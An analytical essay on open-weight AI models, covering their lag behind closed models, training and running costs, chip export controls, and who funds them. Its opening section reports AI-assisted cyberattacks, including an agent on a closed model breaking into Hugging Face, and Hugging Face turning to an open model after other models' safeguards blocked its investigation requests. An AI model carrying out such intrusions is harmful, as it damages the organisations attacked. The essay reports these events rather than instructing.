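Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions were breached within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. GLM-5.3 had been available for a month by then, and in AISI's tests even the older GLM-5.2 was better at hacking than DeepSeek V4-Pro. The attacker apparently didn't need the strongest open model. If so, estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones capture only part of the danger, because many organisations are vulnerable to attackers using weaker models that are already public.

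The breaches don't prove that the attackers needed open weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models as a service, which an attacker could use without downloading anything. An attack on Taiwan's government in August doesn't prove it either. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found the attackers had used open source AI agents, but such agents can run on closed models.

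Defenders have used open models too. In July 2026, Hugging Face said the open model GLM-5.2 had helped it investigate a break-in by an agent running on a closed OpenAI model, Baptista and Chen report. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because safeguards on leading American models had blocked the company's requests. Investigating an attack can involve studying the attacker's code and methods, so requests for help with it may resemble preparation for another attack.

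Zhipu presents GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical, and it offers to scan open source projects for their maintainers. Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models were widely available. The two companies may count flaws differently, so the totals don't measure which model is better.

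Open models may be less far behind at finding flaws than at exploiting them. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already pointed to it. Epoch AI notes that many defenders can search for flaws in parallel, so a cheap model that finds them could be especially valuable. Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

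Defenders still have to fix the flaws they find, and an attacker needs only one that they have missed or haven't yet fixed. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts, on balance, thought AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

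## Whether the economics of open software survive the cost of training

Open-weight models have mostly stayed about half a year behind closed ones, in both hacking and general ability. To stay that close, their developers have to keep paying for new models, and here the comparison with Linux is weakest. Linux's contributors mainly gave their time, but donated time isn't enough to train a model like Kimi K3. The training run is only part of the work, though, and some of the rest looks much more like ordinary software development.

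### Splitting up the work

A programmer can rewrite the part of Linux that controls one network card without changing the rest, but training a model can't be divided this way. At every step, thousands of chips each process some of the text, work out how the weights should change, and combine their results before starting the next step. If the connections between them are slow, the chips have to wait, so companies usually put them close together. A volunteer also can't train only a model's knowledge of chemistry and send it in, because that knowledge isn't stored in a separate part of the weights.

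Defenders of the analogy can point to pooled training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a hundred or more steps, then the sites average their changes and carry on from the result. They exchange data so rarely that ordinary internet connections are enough. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained the model INTELLECT-1 this way, with computers on three continents. It had 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is roughly a hundredth of the training compute Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026. Pooling removes the need for one big data centre, but the contributors still need at least as many chips between them as the data centre would.

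A way to combine separately trained expert models would let people divide the work properly, but Lambert compares predicting one to writing science fiction.

Developers can share methods far more easily. GLM-5, the February 2026 model behind Zhipu's later releases, uses sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long texts by concentrating on the most important tokens. Zhipu took this technique from DeepSeek, according to the model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026).

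Different people can also build the simulated tasks for post-training independently. Each task needs a workspace, an assignment and a way to check the result. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Zhipu needed more tasks for GLM-5.3 than its own developers could build, so it had AI agents build some. A separate AI grader first checked that each task was solvable, and its verdicts counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Volunteers could contribute such tasks much as programmers contribute code to Linux. Prime Intellect already runs a hub for sharing them, though companies still keep many of the best ones private. The analogy with open software therefore holds for methods and training tasks, but not for the training run.

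### Whether improvements flow back

When a company fixes a bug in Linux, the fix can go into the shared version and reach everyone in the next release. Linux's licence helps by requiring anyone who distributes a modified version to make the source code available.

Someone who improves an open model usually produces a fine-tuned variant, such as one that is better at drafting contracts. The original developer can't simply merge such variants into the model, because two of them may change the same weights in conflicting ways, and adding both sets of changes can make the model worse at both tasks. The small LoRA corrections that impressed Sernau at Google can sometimes be combined, but each fits only one base model, so people have to make them again for the next one.

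Hugging Face's page for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in a month but lists only three fine-tuned variants. It also lists 37 quantised versions, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. These help users but don't make the model more capable. The count of fine-tuned variants leaves out those that companies keep private, and smaller models are much cheaper to adapt. Still, very little of what users do with GLM-5.3 comes back in a form that Zhipu could use in its next model.

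The developer of an open model does get knowledge back, because researchers who experiment on the model publish what they learn, and the developer can use their findings next time. The analogy with open software therefore holds for ideas but not for the finished work.

### Labour and chips

Epoch AI broke down the spending of three developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Anthropic. MiniMax and Zhipu published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports, so they are less certain.

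| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Zhipu spent about two and a half times as much on research compute as on staff, and MiniMax's ratio was about three to one. The analogy with open-source software fails most clearly here. Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers can benefit from unpaid work through a better reputation, but a company needs money to cover a $183 million computing bill.

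The best reply is that good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and they cost less in China. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI's Ho. A smaller developer may also be more willing to try a risky method, because a failed run costs it less. But it needs chips to find out whether a new method works at scale, and the richer developers have good researchers too.

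### What a model costs

In its December 2024 technical report for V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also excluded salaries.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a similar method to estimate what other runs cost:

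**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. An H800's peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The table uses 25% and $2. Its compute figures for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the others come from the rule of six operations per active weight per token.

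| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Rough cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | $15 million |
| A model with 100 billion active weights and 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | $40 million |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $150 million |

The result for V3 is close to DeepSeek's own figure. Within Denain and Wu's ranges, the true costs could be anywhere from about half to two and a half times these estimates. The model in the fourth row is roughly the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Moonshot may have used more or less training text than assumed here.

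A well-funded startup can afford most of these runs, but it also has to pay for the work that leads up to them. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% for Zhipu and 22.6% for MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million.

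Much of the rest goes to experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to know its method works before committing to a long run. Developers also use compute to generate training data and to train models they never release.

Followers should be able to skip some experimentation, because they can see what has already worked. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in the share of spending that goes to final training runs and found little. MiniMax's higher share fits the theory, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models, and Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. The dollar amounts differ much more. Zhipu spent about $190 million in a year on everything besides its final runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion. Zhipu may have avoided a great deal of experimentation without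 this showing in its share, or it may have had less money to spend.

The American leaders have since moved much further ahead in spending. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic outspent MiniMax and Zhipu together by more than ten to one in 2025, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). That ratio probably overstates the gap for China as a whole, since MiniMax and Zhipu are much smaller than Alibaba. The largest cloud companies, which supply much of the American leaders' compute, expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

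### Maintained or replaced

A company can run Linux for decades and install fixes as they are released. Most of the code in each new release is old code that still works. But a new base model starts from random weights, so its developer pays for all of pre-training again.

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly AI models and the know-how behind them lose value. After a year, the median frontier model on OpenRouter kept about 4% of its early share of revenue, so by this measure the weights lost nearly all their commercial value. The know-how that a developer carries over into its next model lost only about 39% to 50% of its value in a year, similar to the 33% to 55% that American national accountants assume for software.

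OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually readily, so this is an extreme case. How quickly a model loses share also depends on the job. One frontier model lost half its share of programming use in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in seven months, but its share of translation didn't fall. In a job like translation, an open model can stay useful for years, as an old version of Linux can. The comparison with Linux fails in programming, where a developer that stops training new models quickly loses share.

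### Running costs

Copying a model's weights is nearly free, as with any software, but running a large model isn't. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion weights, so even at one byte each it wouldn't fit in the memory of a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago. Few of the people who download it can run it themselves, so fewer of them can look for its faults.

But developers of closed models also have to pay to run them, so an open model can still be cheaper to use. On Artificial Analysis's index, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 60 at a cost of $0.68 per task, while the closed model Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and cost $2.34. The price difference was much smaller for Grok 4.6, another closed model, which scored 61 and cost $0.84.

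The discount may be shrinking. Yicai's *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (2026) reports that average prices for text from Chinese models rose from about 12 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to 22 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by about 80%, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Claude Fable 5. Yicai attributes the American cuts mainly to competition from Chinese models.

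Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, by training a smaller model on more text. GLM-5 was trained on about 700 tokens per active weight, about 35 times the ratio that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to be most economical when counting only the cost of training. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens per active weight had grown about threefold a year in open models. A closed developer keeps the resulting savings, but when an open developer pays for the extra training, rival hosts and their customers get much of the benefit. The analogy with open software holds in part, since open models are often cheaper to use, but someone has to pay to run the model for every answer.

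### Standards and switching

Customers find it hard to leave software they have built their own programs around. This protected Unix at first and later helped Linux keep the users it had won.

The analogy with open software mostly fails on switching, because models are easier to swap. Zhang and colleagues point out that a customer of OpenRouter can change models by editing one piece of text. Zhipu ran many of its published tests of GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Customers can therefore move to open models quickly, but they can leave just as quickly for a better closed model.

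Lambert has found that many companies set up an open model once, see that it works well enough, and never replace it. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers because they have to check each new model against their own systems. The shared software for running models could also become a lasting standard, but it would work with whichever open model came next.

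### How chip controls affect the gap

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for Chinese customers. It has the same peak speed but poorer memory and slower connections to other chips, which matters when thousands of them work together. The US government banned sales of the H800 in October 2023 and has changed the rules several times since.

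These controls can't easily prevent a run the size of Kimi K2.5's. At 25% utilisation, about 3,000 H800s could finish it in three months. A run the size of GPT-5's would need about 34,000 to finish in the same time. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The controls matter more outside the final run, because a developer short of chips can try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers, and will have more trouble with the next, larger model.

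Chinese developers can get around the export controls by renting chips through cloud companies, buying smuggled ones or using Chinese chips. Zhipu, for example, adapted GLM-5 to seven kinds of Chinese chip. Ho expects the controls and slow growth in Chinese chip production to keep the compute gap from narrowing much for two or three years, and thinks it could widen as American companies open data centres with millions of chips. After that, the outlook depends on how well China's chip industry does.

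Suppose the controls doubled the leaders' advantage in compute, from tenfold to twentyfold. If training compute grows fivefold and methods become ten times more efficient each year, the lag would grow by about two months under the lag formula. The controls could lengthen it further only if they kept widening the compute gap year after year.

Chip controls apply only to Chinese developers. Amazon can buy any chips it is willing to pay for, yet its Ergo model was much further behind closed models at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. If the controls did hold Chinese developers back, American companies could still publish strong open models, but so far they have been less successful at this than Chinese developers.

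### A tenth of the compute, six months later

Epoch AI's estimates make open developers look very efficient. OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, a closed model released on 7 August 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much, to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released on 27 January 2026. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.

1. Moonshot used 6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 5.8 × 10²⁴, or about 11.4 times less compute.
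2. The releases were 173 days apart, which is 0.474 years.
3. If better methods explain all of the difference, the yearly gain in efficiency is 11.4 raised to the power 1/0.474, or about 170-fold.

Published estimates are much lower. For each one, the table shows how much the compute needed would fall over 173 days and how much of the 11.4-fold difference would remain unexplained.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain in 173 days | Left unexplained |
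|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 6.8-fold |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1.9-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Ho | 10-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3.7-fold | 3.1-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7.0-fold | 1.6-fold |

MIRI's analysis doesn't quite rule out 170-fold. The overall guess in it is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. But this is an estimate of catch-up progress, which includes everything that makes it cheaper to repeat what someone else has done, not only public methods.

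The compute estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong, since Epoch labels it speculative. If OpenAI used a third as much, the implied gain drops from 170-fold to about 17-fold. The scores are also uncertain, with 90% ranges of 146 to 158 for GPT-5 and 145 to 155 for Kimi K2.5, so the real difference in ability could be much larger than two points.

The choice of models matters just as much. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147 and may have taken 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though Epoch calls this figure speculative too. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 instead of GPT-5 would give an absurd gain of about 3,000-fold a year.

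An even better reason to distrust the 170-fold figure is that an open developer was already getting close to GPT-5's score with far less compute. Thirteen days before GPT-5 came out, Alibaba released a version of its open model Qwen3-235B that scores 146 and took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Over the next six months, open models gained about two points with a fifth more compute. Most of the difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 is therefore a difference between developers, which the calculation wrongly counts as progress over time.

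Several things could make open developers look this efficient:

- **Closed models' outputs.** Training on these gives open developers the benefit of compute that someone else paid for.
- **Better data.** In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho attributes much of the measured progress to better data, which developers don't always share.
- **Longer reasoning.** A model can make up for less training by working longer on each answer.
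- **Practice for tests.** Tuning to public tests may have raised Kimi K2.5's score more than GPT-5's.
- **Missing compute.** MIRI's author warns that estimates of training compute usually leave out post-training, so Kimi K2.5's true total may be higher.

Comparing two models from the same developer avoids some of these problems. A MIRI analysis found that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons before it answers and uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run, which shifts some of the cost from the developer to the user.

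### Why costs fall for followers and rise for leaders

The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year, but the leaders keep aiming for higher levels. Suppose again that methods become ten times more efficient each year and leaders use five times as much compute. A model that costs $100 million to train this year would cost $10 million next year, but by then the leader would be spending $500 million on a better one.

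Reaching today's level gets cheaper over time, but staying a fixed distance behind the leader does not. A developer that wants to stay six months behind needs about a seventh of the leader's compute, which costs $14 million this year and $71 million next year, the same fivefold rise the leader faces. If it kept spending $14 million, its models would still improve a great deal, but in a year it would be about eleven months behind instead of six.

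Volunteers could take twenty years to overtake Unix with Linux because they didn't need five times as many programmers every year to keep up. But an open AI developer whose budget stops growing soon falls behind, even though the model it could build today would have been remarkable two years earlier.

### Whether post-training lowers the barrier

GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, which suggests a cheaper way to keep up. *智谱发布GLM-5.3 后训练Scaling提升智能上界* (可, 2026) reports that Zhipu gave the model tens of times as many long tasks to practise on and trained it for much longer. The score on Artificial Analysis's index rose from 53 to 60 within two months. In Zhipu's own results, the score on one hard test of work in a computer terminal rose from 4.6% to 28.3%.

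This is the best evidence that a model can improve the way software does, by building on existing work. It also helps outsiders, who can start from published weights and skip a pre-training run costing perhaps $15 million. A small team could then concentrate on one kind of work, where it might match a much larger developer.

Zhipu hasn't published what the extra training cost. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because the model has to generate long attempts before it can learn from them, so the same amount of computation can easily cost twice as much. Building and checking the tasks also takes money and skill.

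Post-training improves some abilities more than others. GLM-5.3 answered only 34% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, well below other leading models. Zhipu believes its base model is still far from its limits. Even if that's true, closed developers can apply the same kind of training to stronger base models, using many more chips.

Post-training may not keep delivering gains for little compute. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to keep expanding reinforcement learning at the rate at that time for only another year or two before reaching the limits of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Post-training compute can grow tens of times over while it is a small part of the total. Once it matches pre-training compute, every further increase takes many more chips, and a developer with a tenth of the leaders'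 compute is again at a disadvantage.

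## Who pays for models that are given away

Anyone who buys those chips to train an open-weight model is paying for a product that competitors can copy for free. Some funders expect to earn the money back on something else they sell, others are spending investors' money to win customers, and governments have their own aims. Open-weight models can stay a steady distance behind closed ones only if enough of these funders keep paying as models get more expensive.

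### Cheap complements

The programmer Joel Spolsky explained the most common business reason in his 2002 blog essay *Strategy Letter V*. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, like cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other, so cheap flights to Miami increase demand for hotel rooms there. A company therefore gains when many suppliers offer interchangeable versions of its product's complement, because competition pushes the price down to the lowest they can sustain.

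Microsoft did this to the PC when it gave IBM a non-exclusive licence to its operating system, so that it could sell the same system to every company that copied IBM's machine. Competition drove PC prices down, more people bought PCs, and each PC needed an operating system. In Spolsky's view, IBM later paid for open source software for a similar reason. It was becoming a consulting company, and customers who spend less on software can spend more on consultants.

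The strategy works only if the company still has something profitable to sell. Sun Microsystems made computers, so it had good reason to support free software. But Sun also promoted Java, which let the same program run on anyone's computer and so made Sun's machines easier to replace. Spolsky thought this would leave Sun without an advantage in either hardware or software.

### When a release pays

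Suppose, using invented figures, that a cloud company spends $400 million developing a model. If it keeps the model closed, it makes a $300 million profit from selling access. If it publishes the weights, rivals can host the model too, and that profit falls to $100 million. But the free model leads customers to spend an extra $5 billion on rented computers across the industry, and cloud companies keep 40 cents of each dollar as profit.

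| Millions of dollars | Closed | Published, by a company with 20% of the cloud market | Published, by a company with 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from selling access | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Extra profit from renting out computers | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| Cost of development | −400 | −400 | −400 |
| Result | −100 | 100 | −200 |

A company with more than 10% of the market makes more money by publishing its model than by keeping it closed, because the extra cloud profit exceeds the $200 million it gives up. The development cost doesn't affect this choice, because the company has already spent the money, but it does affect whether there will be another model. A company needs 15% of the market to recover the full development cost, so one with 12% would lose money on the model even though publishing it was the better option.

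The company with 20% would do better still if someone else published an equally good model, because it would collect the extra $400 million without spending anything on development. Each company that sells complements therefore has a reason to let another pay for the model. If that company stops paying, the others have more reason to fund a model themselves.

### Chips and cloud services

Nvidia's motive is the simplest. It sells chips, and almost everyone who trains or runs a model needs them. In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia sold about $130 billion of chips and related products. It keeps roughly 70 cents of each dollar after production costs, so a $500 million model would pay for itself if it raised sales by about half a per cent. Nvidia publishes its own open models, Nemotron, and in 2025 it led a $2 billion investment in Reflection AI, an American startup that promised to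 build open models at the frontier.

Nvidia also gains from having many customers. If a few closed developers ran most of the world's AI, they could bargain over prices or design their own chips. Thousands of companies running open models would find both much harder. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July 2026 industry letter in defence of open weights, which went from 25 signatories to 132 within days, according to Caixin Global. Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among those who joined.

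Nvidia can afford to keep paying for open models as costs rise, as long as its profits rise too. But it could end up in Sun's position, because open models also run on other companies' chips. Spolsky argued that software can easily make hardware interchangeable, while hardware makers find it very hard to do the same to software. Nvidia also doesn't need to fund the best open model while other developers keep producing good ones.

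Amazon rents out computers and sells its own chips, so it earns money when customers run its new Ergo model in its cloud instead of on their own machines. Millward reports that a faster version, so far offered only as a limited preview, runs on Amazon's Trainium chips and generates 2,200 tokens a second, compared with more than 400 for the standard service. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says it is unclear how easily others will be able to run the model at first.

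Amazon also sells a better model than Ergo, the one it gives away. It tested both models on tasks from its own business that it had kept out of Ergo's training, and Ergo scored 65 while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Claude models through its cloud, so customers who need a better model than Ergo can switch to Claude and still pay Amazon.

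But Amazon makes money from other developers' models too. It plans to adapt some of them to its fastest chips, and in September it was discussing a deal to host Moonshot's Kimi. If hosting Kimi were just as profitable, Amazon would have little reason to spend more on Ergo. Its best reason to continue is that some American customers won't use a Chinese model, or fear that the government will one day stop them from using one.

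Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, has been more selective. It published dozens of Qwen models in many sizes but kept its 2025 flagships, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, closed. The smaller models attract developers to Alibaba's cloud, and customers who want the strongest model have to pay Alibaba for access. If more cloud companies adopted this policy, there would be plenty of open models, but they would lag further behind closed ones.

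### Meta's change of course

When Mark Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux in July 2024, he also explained why Meta could afford to give it away. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it gave up little by not selling access to its models. Zuckerberg resented depending on Apple, whose rules limit what Meta's apps can do on an iPhone, and he didn't want another company to have the same power over Meta's AI. A free model made it harder for OpenAI or Google to gain that power and reduced what they could charge.

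Giving away a model to weaken rivals is worthwhile only while the model is good enough to compete with theirs. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta then rebuilt its AI team at great expense and kept the first models in its new Muse series closed. A company that hopes to sell its best models has more to lose by publishing them, and Meta had also become less certain of the benefits.

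Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that Meta released Glimmer under a permissive licence and promised developers access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay published that day, Zuckerberg argued that rival labs build AI mainly for companies and governments, and that their success would shift power away from individuals. He also wanted the United States to lower barriers for open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

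In October Meta published Muse Spark Open. AFP's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Six weeks later, Muse Spark Open scored 28 in Amazon's tests of its own business tasks, less than half of Ergo's 65 or Kimi K3.1 Pro's 59. Amazon chose the tasks, but the difference is large. Meta is publishing models again, but other developers' models determine how far open models are behind closed ones.

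OpenAI's gpt-oss models had a more defensive purpose. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI published the two models that August, and two days later it released GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed. Developers who wanted an open model could now choose an American one from OpenAI instead of DeepSeek or Qwen. OpenAI gave up little revenue because those developers weren't going to pay for its best model.

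A company can still afford a release like this as costs rise, because it can make the model as small as it likes. For the same reason, such releases won't necessarily keep the lag between open and closed models steady. OpenAI needs an open model good enough to keep developers interested, but it has good reason not to publish one that competes with its flagship.

### Startups that publish their main product

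Spolsky's argument fits Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek less well. They have no large cloud or chip business to profit from a free model, so they are giving away the main thing they make. They hope publishing their models will attract customers for their own services, as well as good researchers and investors.

Zhipu's finances are the best documented, because it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was 954 million yuan (about $140 million), five times as much as a year earlier. It still lost 2.07 billion yuan, according to 李 (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. Research and development alone cost 2.13 billion yuan, more than twice its revenue.

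Customers still pay Zhipu to run its models even though it publishes the weights. Its revenue from API access reached 825 million yuan, 28 times as much as a year earlier, while sales of models that customers install on their own machines fell by more than half. The average price of access roughly doubled, although competition from rival hosts ought to push it down towards the cost of providing the service. The higher price and a fall of about 80% in cost per token raised Zhipu's gross margin on access from slightly below zero to 24.6%.

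Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reports that Zhipu's annualised revenue from its online platform reached $1.6 billion in August, up from $1 billion in early July. That figure is August revenue multiplied by twelve, so it doesn't show what the company will earn in a year. If the gross margin stayed at 24.6%, revenue at that rate would bring in about $390 million a year in gross profit. That would cover roughly 60% of research spending at the first-half rate, compared with the 12% that gross profit covered in the first half.

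Investors have covered the difference. In July, Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares at HK$1,588 each, nearly 14 times the January listing price of HK$116.20. The share price had been as high as HK$2,980 in June, and by the end of August it was down to HK$1,195. A company that has to sell shares to fund its next model can't count on a high price when it needs the money.

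Moonshot is at an earlier stage. Its annualised revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). In May it raised over $2 billion from investors including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned mobile operator China Mobile. By September it had filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong and hoped to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, wrote that the listing could raise $5 billion and that American export controls restrict chips but not capital. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank were among the banks working on the listing.

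DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that open source was more about culture than business, and he thought it helped attract talented people. In 2026 DeepSeek also turned to outside investors. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang planned to lead the funding round himself and repeatedly told investors that the company's aim was artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. One round raised nearly $16 billion from Chinese technology investors and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. As a private company, DeepSeek doesn't have to publish its revenue or losses.

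| | Zhipu | Moonshot | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $1.6 billion (August 2026) | $300 million (June 2026) | – |
| Loss | About $300 million (January–June 2026) | – | – |
| Large recent funding | $4 billion in new shares | Over $2 billion | Nearly $16 billion |
| Value of the company | About $71 billion (31 August) | $50 billion (September) | About $74 billion (September) |
| Stock market listing | Hong Kong, January 2026 | Filed confidentially for Hong Kong | Private |

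In June, investors valued Moonshot at more than 160 times its annualised revenue. They are evidently paying for future growth, and a popular open model is a quick way for a little-known company to show that it can compete. Publishing its models could benefit the company less once it is well known and investors want profits.

A shortage of chips gives these companies another reason to publish their models. When Kimi K3 came out, demand was so strong that Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers. It loses little by letting other companies host the model for customers it has no capacity to serve. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve everyone, it would lose a sale each time a customer chose a rival host.

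Other startups profit from open models without having to publish the best one. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started in 2025, sells a service called Tinker for customising open-weight models. The company benefits whenever a better open model appears, whoever paid to train it. Such companies increase demand for open models, but they can't replace the developers that train those models.

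### Licences that charge the largest users

A developer can publish its weights and still charge the companies that make the most money from them. Meta's Llama licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which kept Meta's largest rivals from using the model freely. In July 2025, Moonshot asked very large commercial users of Kimi K2 only to display the model's name in their products.

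The terms have since become stricter. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found in November 2026 that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and concluded that "the monetization phase has begun". Moonshot was already in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue if they hosted Kimi.

Such deals could make publication easier to sustain. In the worked example, publishing the weights cost the company $200 million in profit from access. If rival hosts paid it $150 million in licence fees, the net cost would fall to $50 million, and a company with as little as 2.5% of the cloud market would recover that cost. Ordinary users could still download the model for free. A developer can also collect fees from a few large hosts much more easily than from thousands of small companies that run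 the model privately.

Licence fees make open models more expensive to use through a host, which reduces their main advantage over closed ones. The fees also depend on hosts agreeing to pay, and a large cloud company with several good open models to choose from can refuse the most expensive.

### State support and possible restrictions in China

China's government wants open models to spread abroad. According to the two House committees, China's State Council, or cabinet, has called for an open source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees also quote researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with an ecosystem that is hard to leave. The committees say leading Chinese developers can sustain heavy losses because they get support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

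State money clearly matters to the Chinese companies that develop these models, although private investors have also put billions into them. The committees have a political interest in presenting Chinese models as a state project, but the evidence that DeepSeek has state-backed investors and that China Mobile has a stake in Moonshot doesn't depend on the committees' account. A government that values influence abroad might keep funding these companies after ordinary investors gave up.

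The Chinese government could also stop companies from publishing open models altogether. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to two people familiar with the talks, the limits could cover open models as well as closed ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who can fund Chinese AI startups. They hadn't decided whether to introduce the restrictions or how broad to make them, and any restrictions might apply only to future models.

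A group of Chinese legal experts proposed one possible system in May. Developers of basic open source tools would only have to register them, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models, which determine how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, would be barred from publication or limited to use within China.

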